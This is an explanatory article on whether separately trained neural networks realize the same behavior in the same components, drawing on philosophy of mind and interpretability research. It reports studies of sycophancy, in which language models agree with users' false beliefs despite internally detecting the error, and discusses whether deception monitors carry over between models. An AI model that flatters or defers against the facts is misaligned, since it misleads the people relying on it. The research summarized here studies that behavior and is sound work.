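# Multiple realizability in neural networks: whether different training routes put the same behavior in different components

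## What it means for one behavior to have several implementations

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. A digital watch and an analogue watch both keep time, but they have different parts and need different repairs. Philosophers developed the idea for minds and brains, but it also applies to artificial neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Two networks can reach the same answers through different internal parts. The mechanism that produces a behavior in a given network is called the behavior's realizer in that network.

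This matters in practice because researchers now modify or monitor specific parts of networks. They try to correct a stored fact by changing the weights of one layer, remove dangerous knowledge from chosen parameters, or check an internal signal for signs of deception. Each method relies on a localization, a claim that a behavior or piece of knowledge depends on specific components or parameters. If a second training run puts the same behavior in different components, a localization that was correct for the first network is unreliable for the second.

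### The thesis in the philosophy of mind

The modern debate began with a 1967 essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). Putnam argued against the view that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Its defenders would have to find one such state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could not occur in any creature unable to feel pain. The view also covered every other psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it. If hunger has one physical correlate in a mammal and another in an octopus, the view is false, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists. He proposed that psychological states are instead functional states, defined entirely by a table that gives, for each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the probability of the next state and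 of each motor output. The table does not specify what the states physically consist of.

Putnam wrote that similar behavior in two systems is some reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. He also granted that separate histories sometimes produce the same structure, as when octopuses and mammals evolved virtually identical eyes from different kinds of cells. He considered it an empirical question whether pain also evolved the same physical basis in different species. The same question arises for networks that start from different random weights.

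Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to every science above physics. His example was Gresham's law, a generalization about monetary exchange. Some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others a signed check. Each is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and that list would not appear in any law of physics. Fodor thought that localizing functions in the brain might face the same problem. If nervous systems typically reach a given psychological end by a wide variety of neurological means, he wrote, then the attempt to pair structures with functions is "foredoomed".

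Studying a brain, or the inside of one network, can teach us about a function even when other systems implement it differently. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare this to working out the rules of chess by watching a game. A pawn doesn't have to be a particular piece of wood, and people can play with coconuts in the sand, but if the front-row pieces all share a size and shape, that is a good clue that they all move alike. Similarly, studying one network's internals can reveal a method that other networks carry out with different parts.

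The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes multiple realizability, the possibility of different realizers, from multiple realization, their actual occurrence. The possibility is easy to show for neural networks, because we can write two programs for the same task and convert both into weights. The open question is what training actually produces.

### Two objections that set the standard

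In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argued that the thesis owed its appeal to a mismatch in level of detail. Philosophers described mental states coarsely, so that a human and an octopus could both count as hungry, but described brain states so finely that almost any anatomical difference made two states distinct. This mismatch nearly guarantees multiple realization. If both mental and brain states are described coarsely, the two species share the hunger and the corresponding brain activity. With fine descriptions of both, the brains differ, but so does the hunger, since the octopus seeks different foods in different ways. The right level of detail depends on the purpose of the comparison. Their evidence came from brain mapping. Korbinian Brodmann's work on the cortex drew on 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same numbers across them. Brain imaging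 studies average over many people, and the averages would show little if each person used different regions.

It is easy to make the same mistake with networks by describing the behavior coarsely and the mechanism finely. Suppose two language models both score 90 percent on an addition test, and the parts that matter most are in layer 10 of one and layer 14 of the other. "Does addition" is a much coarser description than "layer 10." If we describe the mechanism coarsely too, both models add somewhere in their middle layers, and the difference disappears. If we instead describe the behavior finely, we would list which sums each model gets wrong. If one model drops carries and the other garbles long numbers, they have two behaviors with two mechanisms, rather than one behavior with two implementations.

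In reply to the objection, Ken Aizawa, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, denies that psychological function plays the role in brain mapping that Bechtel and Mundale give it, and denies that multiple realization would rule out comparisons between species. McGrath and Russin point out that one can always trivially restore a one-to-one match by defining the parts by their function, so that "prefrontal cortex" means whatever handles executive function. But then a silicon chip can have a prefrontal cortex, and multiple realization reappears one level down. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, may be tempted to do the same. If a "noun phrase head" is by definition whichever part tracks noun phrases, then finding one in every model does not settle whether the models work alike. Despite these replies, the demand for a matched grain still holds as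 a rule of method, even if it does not refute multiple realizability.

Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger ask which differences between devices make them distinct realizations of a function. Shapiro's example is a pair of waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminum. They count as a single realization because the difference in metal doesn't affect how they pull corks. Shapiro uses this to build a dilemma. If two devices share the properties that matter to the function, they are not distinct realizations. If they share few of those properties, hardly any generalization holds of both except trivial ones like "all mousetraps can catch mice," and it is doubtful that they belong to one kind.

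In the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), Polger and Shapiro turned the point into a test. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind only if:

- one scheme of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind;
- another scheme puts them in different kinds;
- the features that separate them in the other scheme are among those that make them alike in the one;
- that difference is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

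A digital watch and an analogue watch count as different implementations of the same thing because they differ in the mechanisms that keep time. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length do not count as different implementations. Nor do a digital watch and an hourglass, because an hourglass is not enough like a watch to count as the same kind of thing.

A famous experiment on ferrets is a weaker example of multiple realizability than it first appeared. Scientists redirected the animals' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see, which suggested that different tissue was performing the same function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records two objections from skeptics. The rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so the function was less similar than it seemed. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the distinctive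 anatomy of visual cortex, so the mechanism was less different.

Critics find the test too strict. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that it would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which a system keeps its function although its lower-level mechanisms change. Aizawa defends what he calls compensatory differences, in which one property changes, another changes to make up for it, and exactly the same function results. The dispute matters for neural networks because their weights compensate for one another in this way all the time. But a strict test is still useful for networks, where there are enormous numbers of trivial differences.

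### Parts, tools and training routes

Most of the evidence on language models concerns transformers, the standard architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which passes each token's vector separately through a wide row of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Leaving out some scaling steps, a typical layer changes the stream x to x′ = x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + …, and then to x′ + MLP(x′). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. Layers, heads,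 MLP blocks and neurons are all components, and a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behavior.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the parts engineers designed, such as neurons, parameters and attention heads, often don't map cleanly onto meaningful roles. They also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a way of dividing it up by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and control the network. Researchers therefore also work with directions. A direction is a vector in activation space (the space of a network's internal values) whose presence is associated with a concept or behavior, and it usually spans many neurons.

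Four tools do most of the work in what follows:

- **Ablation** removes or neutralizes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures what changes in the model's output. It can understate a component's role when later components make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.
- **Activation patching** copies a component's activation from one run into another. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", transfer one head's activation from the Paris run to the Rome run, and see whether the answer shifts toward Paris.
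- **A probe** is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it.
- **Steering** adds a direction to the residual stream, and its counterpart takes the direction out. For a direction d of length one, removal replaces x with x − (x·d)d. Either intervention tests whether the direction affects behavior or merely accompanies it.

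A network can acquire a behavior through different training routes. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A random seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. A rerun repeats the same recipe with a new seed, which is the smallest change of route. Changing the training data is a larger change.

Further training usually follows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. Common forms include DPO (direct preference optimization) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes those more likely.

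LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the weight update and works with any of these objectives. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the network uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an update of rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

### Four ways for two networks to be the same

Two networks have the same behavior on a chosen set of inputs if their answers match or agree within a stated margin. This agreement doesn't show how they behave on other inputs or how either network works internally.

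Two networks use the **same algorithm** when they go through the same steps, at some stated level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a clear example of networks whose outputs agree even though their algorithms differ. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, or it can check for duplicates by counting, since ten numbers drawn from ten values without repetition must include them all. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored at least 96 percent.

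They then compared the networks' internal representations with a score that is high when two networks are about as similar to each other as each is to its own variants. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between sorters and counters, so networks that behave identically can use different methods, and the difference can be detected in their representations. The sorting networks also differ among themselves, for instance in whether they sort upward or downward. Whether those are two algorithms or one depends on the level of abstraction, which is Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain in a formal setting. Sun and Toneva found that a definition of equivalence that fixes no level gives pathological results. Because the networks were hand-coded, the experiment shows that such differences are possible, but not how often training produces a sorter from one seed and a counter from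 another. Trained networks pose a further difficulty, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several incompatible algorithms can fit a single network by the usual tests.

**Same representation up to relabeling.** Let a(x) and b(x) be the activations of two networks on input x. The representations match if one fixed map M makes b(x) approximately equal to M·a(x) for every relevant input. M might reorder neurons, rotate the whole residual stream, or apply another linear transformation. The more freedom M has, the easier it is to find a match, so a claimed match means little unless the allowed maps are specified. Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between a representation's content (what it is about) and its vehicle (the internal activity that carries it). Two networks can share a content, such as whether a sentence is negative, even if no simple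 map takes one vehicle to the other.

Two networks implement a behavior at the **same component address** when it depends on the component with the same label in both, such as layer 4, head 2. The layer number in such a label is meaningful, but the head number is arbitrary. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines finding two noun phrase heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, a small research model with six layers of four heads each. If the model were retrained with a new seed, there would be basically no reason to expect the same head numbers. All the heads in a layer read the same stream and their outputs are summed, so their order makes no difference. The order of the layers does matter, because they run in sequence and a later layer can build on the output of an earlier one.

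In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott proposes comparing circuits along five axes: their depth, their function, when they appear in training, how they relate to other components, and where they lie in weight space. He envisions a typology of models that would predict which pairs of models share mechanisms, and along which axes.

Claims about localization differ in how much of this they need:

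| Claim | What has to match |
|---|---|
| "Both models refuse requests for malware." | Outputs on the tested requests |
| "Models of this family all add numbers by the same method." | Algorithm, at a stated level of detail |
| "This probe can carry over to a rerun once we translate the activations." | Representation, up to the chosen kind of map |
| "This probe works on a rerun as it stands." | Representation and coordinates, with no relabeling |
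| "Edit the MLP block in layer 17 to change this kind of fact." | Address, down to the layer and block |
| "Switch off head 3 in layer 9 in the next version too." | Full address, including the arbitrary index |

A claim about one frozen network requires none of these matches, only evidence that the component produces the behavior in that network. But people rarely leave a network frozen. When they fine-tune it after an edit, or use a monitor built for an earlier model on a newer one, their claim involves two networks and the table applies. A claim to have removed knowledge has a different requirement, which is that no other part of the same network still contains it.

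### Two neurons that trade places

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show why a changed address proves so little. Write relu(z) for the function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the network compute

y = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x).

Neuron 1 computes relu(x) and responds only to positive inputs, while neuron 2 computes relu(−x) and responds only to negative ones. The network outputs 8 for an input of 4 and 12 for an input of −4.

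Swapping the two neurons, with each keeping its own incoming and outgoing weights, gives 3·relu(−x) + 2·relu(x), which is the same function for every x. Ablating neuron 1 in the original network changes the output for 4 from 8 to 0 and leaves the output for −4 unchanged. In the swapped network, the same ablation changes the output for −4 from 12 to 0 and leaves the output for 4 unchanged. An edit written for neuron 1 in the first network would therefore damage the wrong half of the function in the second. The networks differ only in how their neurons are labeled, and exchanging the labels makes every activation and ablation result match. A layer with n hidden neurons has n! such orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

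Rescaling produces infinitely many more variants. Because relu(2x) = 2·relu(x), doubling neuron 1's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. On Aizawa's view, this compensation might count as a second realization, but by Polger and Shapiro's test it looks more like the longer minute hand.

Compare a network that has a direct connection from input to output and only one hidden neuron:

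y = −3x + 5·relu(x).

This network also gives 8 for an input of 4 and 12 for −4, and it matches the original on every other input too. But the original uses one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, while this one applies a single rule to all inputs and corrects the result when the input is positive. Ablating its hidden neuron changes the answer for 4 to −12. Ablating any single neuron in the original does not produce that result, and reordering neurons cannot turn one network into the other.

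Even this difference depends on what counts as relabeling. Since x = relu(x) − relu(−x), a linear map converts the original's pair of hidden values into x and relu(x), the pair the other network uses. The two representations therefore count as the same if relabeling includes any linear map, but not if it includes only reordering.

Two networks are evidence of multiple realization only if their components still differ after being relabeled to match as closely as a stated kind of relabeling allows, with the behavior described in as much detail as the components. The remaining difference must also affect how the networks perform the function, as it does when removing a neuron gives 0 in one network and −12 in the other. A report that the important head has moved from index 3 to index 7 is therefore not by itself evidence of multiple realization.

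## The case that networks converge on the same mechanisms

Researchers who expect separately trained networks to end up with the same internals hold some form of the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) states it as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." In the paper, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to something nameable such as a curve or a floppy ear. Because the features and circuits need only be "analogous," the hypothesis predicts similar representations and algorithms, but not that they will be in the same place in each network.

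Olah and colleagues began their argument with image networks. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of a network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which detect edges at particular angles. If later layers also contain meaningful features, Olah and colleagues reasoned, they would not be surprised if those features recurred too and connected in the same ways. They found curve detectors in four different architectures, along with detectors for places where fine texture meets a smooth area. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that better evidence would require finding a feature in many models and showing that the same pattern of weights connects the features in each one. Researchers would also have to rule out look-alikes, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same pictures.

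There are three main reasons to expect convergence. First, all networks trained on human text are exposed to the same regularities, and learning the common ones first reduces error the most. Second, a shared architecture limits the possible mechanisms. In a transformer, only attention heads move information between tokens, so any transformer that copies a name from earlier in a sentence must use them. Third, training changes the weights in small steps that mostly reduce error, which favors solutions that a network can build up gradually.

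Induction heads are the standard example of universality, the convergence of different networks on the same mechanisms. When a text contains A, then B, then A again, these heads raise the score of B as the next token. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as appearing suddenly and in many copies at once, because spare capacity helps the network learn faster. It claims universality only for similar networks trained on similar data, and says that without it, the effort to understand language models is practically doomed. Olah and colleagues were less pessimistic, writing that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

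### One algorithm, changing heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of these ideas in language models. The researchers used Pythia, a family of research models with 154 saved checkpoints each. They followed the circuits for four simple tasks across 300 billion training tokens, in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the best understood task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much corrupting each connection would hurt the model's performance, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of that performance.

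Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head raised the score of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"). It lost that function late in training, just as a head six layers later gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

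To see whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the final circuit for the name task. Early heads detect that one name has occurred twice. A second group uses this information to steer the "name-mover" heads toward the other name, which they copy to the output. Another group lowers the score of the repeated name. The researchers then measured, at successive checkpoints, how much of each step's effect passed through the expected type of head. The scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the answer, and they did not change dramatically when particular heads dropped out of the circuit. The larger models also scored high, although they used a type of duplicate-detecting head that the 160-million-parameter circuit lacked.

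Some of this stability comes from the method, because the researchers picked the heads at each checkpoint partly by what they did. But the scores would still have fallen if the model had moved to another algorithm. More seriously, the checkpoints of one run are successive states of a single network, so their agreement is not independent convergence. The agreement between model sizes is better evidence, but every Pythia model had the same training data and basic architecture. Tigges and colleagues also thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show a different pattern.

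### A shared circuit for sycophancy and lying

The broadest recent evidence comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which covers twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Pandey uses "lying" as shorthand for an internal signal that separates false statements from true ones, without making any claim about intent.

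Pandey built two sets of prompts from different trivia questions. In the sycophancy set, a user proposes an answer and asks "Am I correct?", and the answer is wrong in half the prompts and right in the other half. The lying set asks whether a statement is true or false. For each attention head, Pandey then computed

importance = ‖W(v̄₁ − v̄₂)‖,

where v̄₁ and v̄₂ are the head's average outputs on the two halves of a set, and W is the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. A head scores high if it writes something very different when the claim is wrong. In a model with N heads, Pandey took the top √N for each task, rounded up, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Two random lists of that length would share about one head.

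| Model | Heads in total | Length of each list | Heads on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 (67%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 (79%) |

Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40 to 87 percent, with a median of 67 percent. The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of 15 heads were still shared when the lying task was replaced with another that required the same judgment, but only 5 were shared with a version that didn't require it. Pandey also traced how heads affected one another and the output. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the connections that mattered for one task mattered almost equally for the other, with correlations above 0.97.

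The size of the overlap depends on how one ranks the heads. Pandey repeated the ranking in three small models with activation patching, which measures a head's effect on the model's output and not just the size of what the head writes. The overlap was still 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging statements moved only from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that the model still detects the error when it agrees with the user, and that these heads affect deference rather than factual knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads instead lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Factual accuracy stayed at 50 percent, but guessing would score the same on a balanced true-or-false test, so this result cannot show that the model's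 factual knowledge was preserved. In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no detectable effect on sycophancy, which Pandey attributes to redundant pathways.

Pandey also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta made from the same base weights with updated post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39 to 3.5 percent, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one. Pandey takes this to mean that the new training masked the circuit without removing it.

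The comparison supports a weaker conclusion. With the direction removed, the newer model agreed with false beliefs about 30 percent of the time and the older one about 50 percent, so the later training had changed something else too. The counts of 57 and 51 heads also don't establish that the heads are the same in both models. If they are, the models' shared starting weights are enough to explain it.

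### Shared roles without a shared address

Pandey measured the overlap between the same two tasks within each model and did not compare heads across models. Someone who knew the 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B would still have to repeat the whole search to find the 21 in Llama-3.1-8B. The models do share a role, since each has a small group of heads that respond to wrong claims, whether a user believes the claim or the prompt merely states it.

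In six models from four families, the sycophancy and lying directions were most alike between 50 and 80 percent of the way through the network. This range is the closest the models come to a common location, and it may not hold for other behaviors. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models and found that both devoted circuits to the same concepts but processed them at different depths and built the circuits up differently over the layers. With only two models, the comparison could not separate the effects of data, architecture and starting weights.

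*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a partial exception. In all the Llama models and two Qwen models it examined, a few heads matter for nearly every task, and they are typically among the last heads in the first or second layer. Ablating them often made the models repeat themselves or produce degenerate text. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the matching positions are puzzling. Common ancestry or shared training code might explain them as well as convergence would. These heads support general fluency, so their position is little help in locating a specific behavior.

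The twelve models also don't amount to twelve independent tests. Pandey acknowledges that models from the same lab share data and design, but argues that agreement across five labs rules out one lab's data as the explanation. That is reasonable, although all five labs train transformers on human text. The result therefore supports a conditional form of universality, limited to similar networks trained on similar data. It doesn't settle whether two training runs with the same setup would use the same heads.

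### What counts as sycophancy

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviors, and a study's choice of prompts affects which components it finds. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain question with the same question plus a user's wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, information about the opinion reached the last token's residual stream from about layer 12, several layers before the model retrieved an answer at layer 17. A few early "opinion heads" carried this information, and ablating them greatly reduced sycophancy while leaving accuracy mostly intact. Models from Mistral and Google had the same two stages, which is further evidence for a shared algorithm, although the opinion was spread over more heads.

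But these heads have a different function from Pandey's. Both halves of Pandey's prompt set contain an opinion, so a head that only registers which answer the user named should largely cancel out of the comparison, leaving heads that respond to the opinion being wrong. Ablating Chen's heads reduces sycophancy, while ablating Pandey's in Gemma-2-2B increases it. The prompts account for at least part of the difference between the two lists of heads, so the lists alone don't show that different models keep sycophancy in different components. The form of the pressure also matters, since Chen and colleagues found a separate set of heads involved when the user asked only "Are you sure?" without naming an answer.

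Praise is easier to separate from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can do either without the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found the same split inside models. They computed directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), but this fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along one direction changed the corresponding behavior far more than the other two, and this also held in smaller Qwen and Llama models.

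Sycophancy about opinions is a harder case, because models seem to differ. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving way on a fact from adopting a user's opinion on a question with no right answer. They trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the other. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases scored 0.98 on those and 0.91 on opinions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61. The steering directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

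The Gemma probes may have relied partly on wording, because a classifier given only the response text did nearly as well. The steering results are harder to explain that way. In Gemma, steering along either direction changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally, whereas in Llama the opinion direction moved factual sycophancy only half as far as the factual direction did. Pandey's results on opinions were also mixed. In five models, agreement on contested claims used many of the same heads as factual sycophancy, but those heads wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one they used for factual sycophancy. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two therefore depends on whether a study compares heads or directions.

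Researchers can also divide the behavior too finely. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used personas to prompt Gemma-2 into agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onward, a probe distinguished these three modes perfectly, although a classifier reading the responses was only 57.8 percent accurate. According to the abstract, the modes have distinct attention circuitry, but the detailed findings describe a largely shared set of heads, with specialized ones only for warmth. Removing the directions specific to each mode changed the model's behavior by less than 7 percent. The probe therefore shows that the model represents the kind of social situation it is in, which is much weaker than showing that it has three mechanisms for agreeing.

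Mechanisms that seem different can count as the same under a broader definition. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes that factual sycophancy is probably a failure of the way models ordinarily revise answers using information in the prompt, in which they give too much weight to the user's view. If so, two models might share "sycophancy heads" simply because both use information from their prompts, even if one defers to users far more than the other.

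## The case that training can settle on different mechanisms

The clearest evidence against universality comes from small networks. Nobody can trace a language model's whole computation, so when two studies find different attention heads, the prompts or the methods may be responsible. But a network that only adds or sorts numbers is small enough for researchers to work out most of what it does. Sun and Toneva deliberately gave their networks different algorithms, but ordinary training also produces networks that compute the same answers in different ways.

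### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network learned a vector for every number, and in many networks these vectors formed circles. Neel Nanda and others had earlier found a network that adds numbers by adding their angles, a method Zhong and colleagues call Clock. Some of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained used a different method, which they named Pizza.

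A 12-hour clock can illustrate both. On a circle of frequency k, the number t sits at an angle of 360° × kt/12. At frequency one, each hour is 30°, so 3 sits at 90° and 5 at 150°. Their vectors are (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5).

Clock adds the angles. A network has only the coordinates to work with, so it uses the standard identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos 240° = cos 90° · cos 150° − sin 90° · sin 150° = −0.5

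sin 240° = sin 90° · cos 150° + cos 90° · sin 150° = −0.87

The resulting angle is 240°, which represents 8. The network then scores every candidate answer c by how closely its angle matches this one, using cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. Here 8 scores 1, and its neighbors 7 and 9 score 0.87. Clock has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. Attention can do this because it scales the information from each token by a weight that depends on the tokens.

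Pizza averages the two vectors instead. The midpoint of (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, 0.75), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 120° and a distance of 0.87 from the center. Doubling the angle gives 240°, which again represents 8. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the center. For example, 10 + 10 also makes 8, but its average is at 300°. Doubling that gives 600°, which is the same direction as 240°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which gives the algorithm its name.

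A network can roughly double an angle without multiplying its inputs by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two relu neurons can compute an absolute value, since |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z). In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how trained networks double angles more accurately. Many neurons respond to different angles around the circle, and each adds a thin rectangle to a sum that approximates an integral. The exact value of that integral is the score for the doubled angle. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 percent.

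### Where Pizza fails

The price of averaging is that the signal's strength depends on how far apart the inputs are. Pizza's score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is Clock's score multiplied by the length of the average. For 3 + 5, that length is 0.87, so 8 still beats its neighbors, by 0.87 to 0.75. But 1 and 7 sit directly opposite each other, and their average is the center of the circle, which has no angle to double.

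| | 3 + 5 | 1 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Input angles | 90° and 150° | 30° and 210° |
| Clock's result | 240°, length 1 | 240°, length 1 |
| Pizza's average | 120°, length 0.87 | length 0 |
| Pizza's result | 240°, length 0.87 | no signal |

The pairs 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 land on the same central point, although their sums modulo 12 are 10 and 0, so Pizza can't distinguish them on this circle.

The remedy is to add up the scores from several circles with different frequencies. Modulo 59, two numbers that differ by 29 are almost opposite at frequency one, and their signal strength is only 0.03. At frequency two, they almost coincide, and the strength is close to 1. The prime modulus helps because on a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite at every odd frequency, and the even frequencies cannot distinguish 8 from 2.

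Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by reducing a Pizza network to one circle. Its overall accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and its accuracy for certain differences between the inputs fell to zero. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4 percent. A Clock network with three circles was right every time, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

Networks also learn to compensate for this weakness. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons in their Pizza networks carried a weaker second frequency, at twice the main one, which boosts the correct answer in just the cases where the main signal vanishes. As a result, the complete outputs of their main network fit Clock's formula better than Pizza's, and someone who looked only at those outputs would have identified the wrong algorithm. R², the share of variation a formula explains, was 0.98 for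 Clock and 0.86 for Pizza.

### What decides between them

Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention. At an "attention rate" of 1 the heads worked normally, and at 0 they gave every token the same weight. High rates favored Clock, which needs the multiplication that attention provides, while low rates favored Pizza, which can rely on the linear layers and ReLU. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they learned Clock, probably because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

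A defender of universality can accept most of this, since the hypothesis covers only similar networks, and a transformer without working attention is not very similar to one with it. But architecture did not fully determine the mechanism. Zhong and colleagues needed several tries to get a Pizza network with normal attention and a width of 1,024, which suggests that the seed mattered too. In one network with normal attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and later disappeared. Some networks may also be hybrids, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

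Clock and Pizza together cover only a minority of the networks. Clean circles appeared in 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study. There may therefore be more algorithms than the two named ones, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm.

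### A shared method with different ingredients

Changing only the random seed can alter which pieces a network builds while leaving its general method intact. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied this in *A Toy Model of Universality* using groups, sets of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Examples include modular addition, where each number acts as a turn of a dial, and the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. In the card example, the network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

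Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve such tasks using representations in the mathematical sense, which is narrower than the sense used for a network's activations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices for two operations gives the matrix for their combination, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is Clock's formula up to a factor of two.

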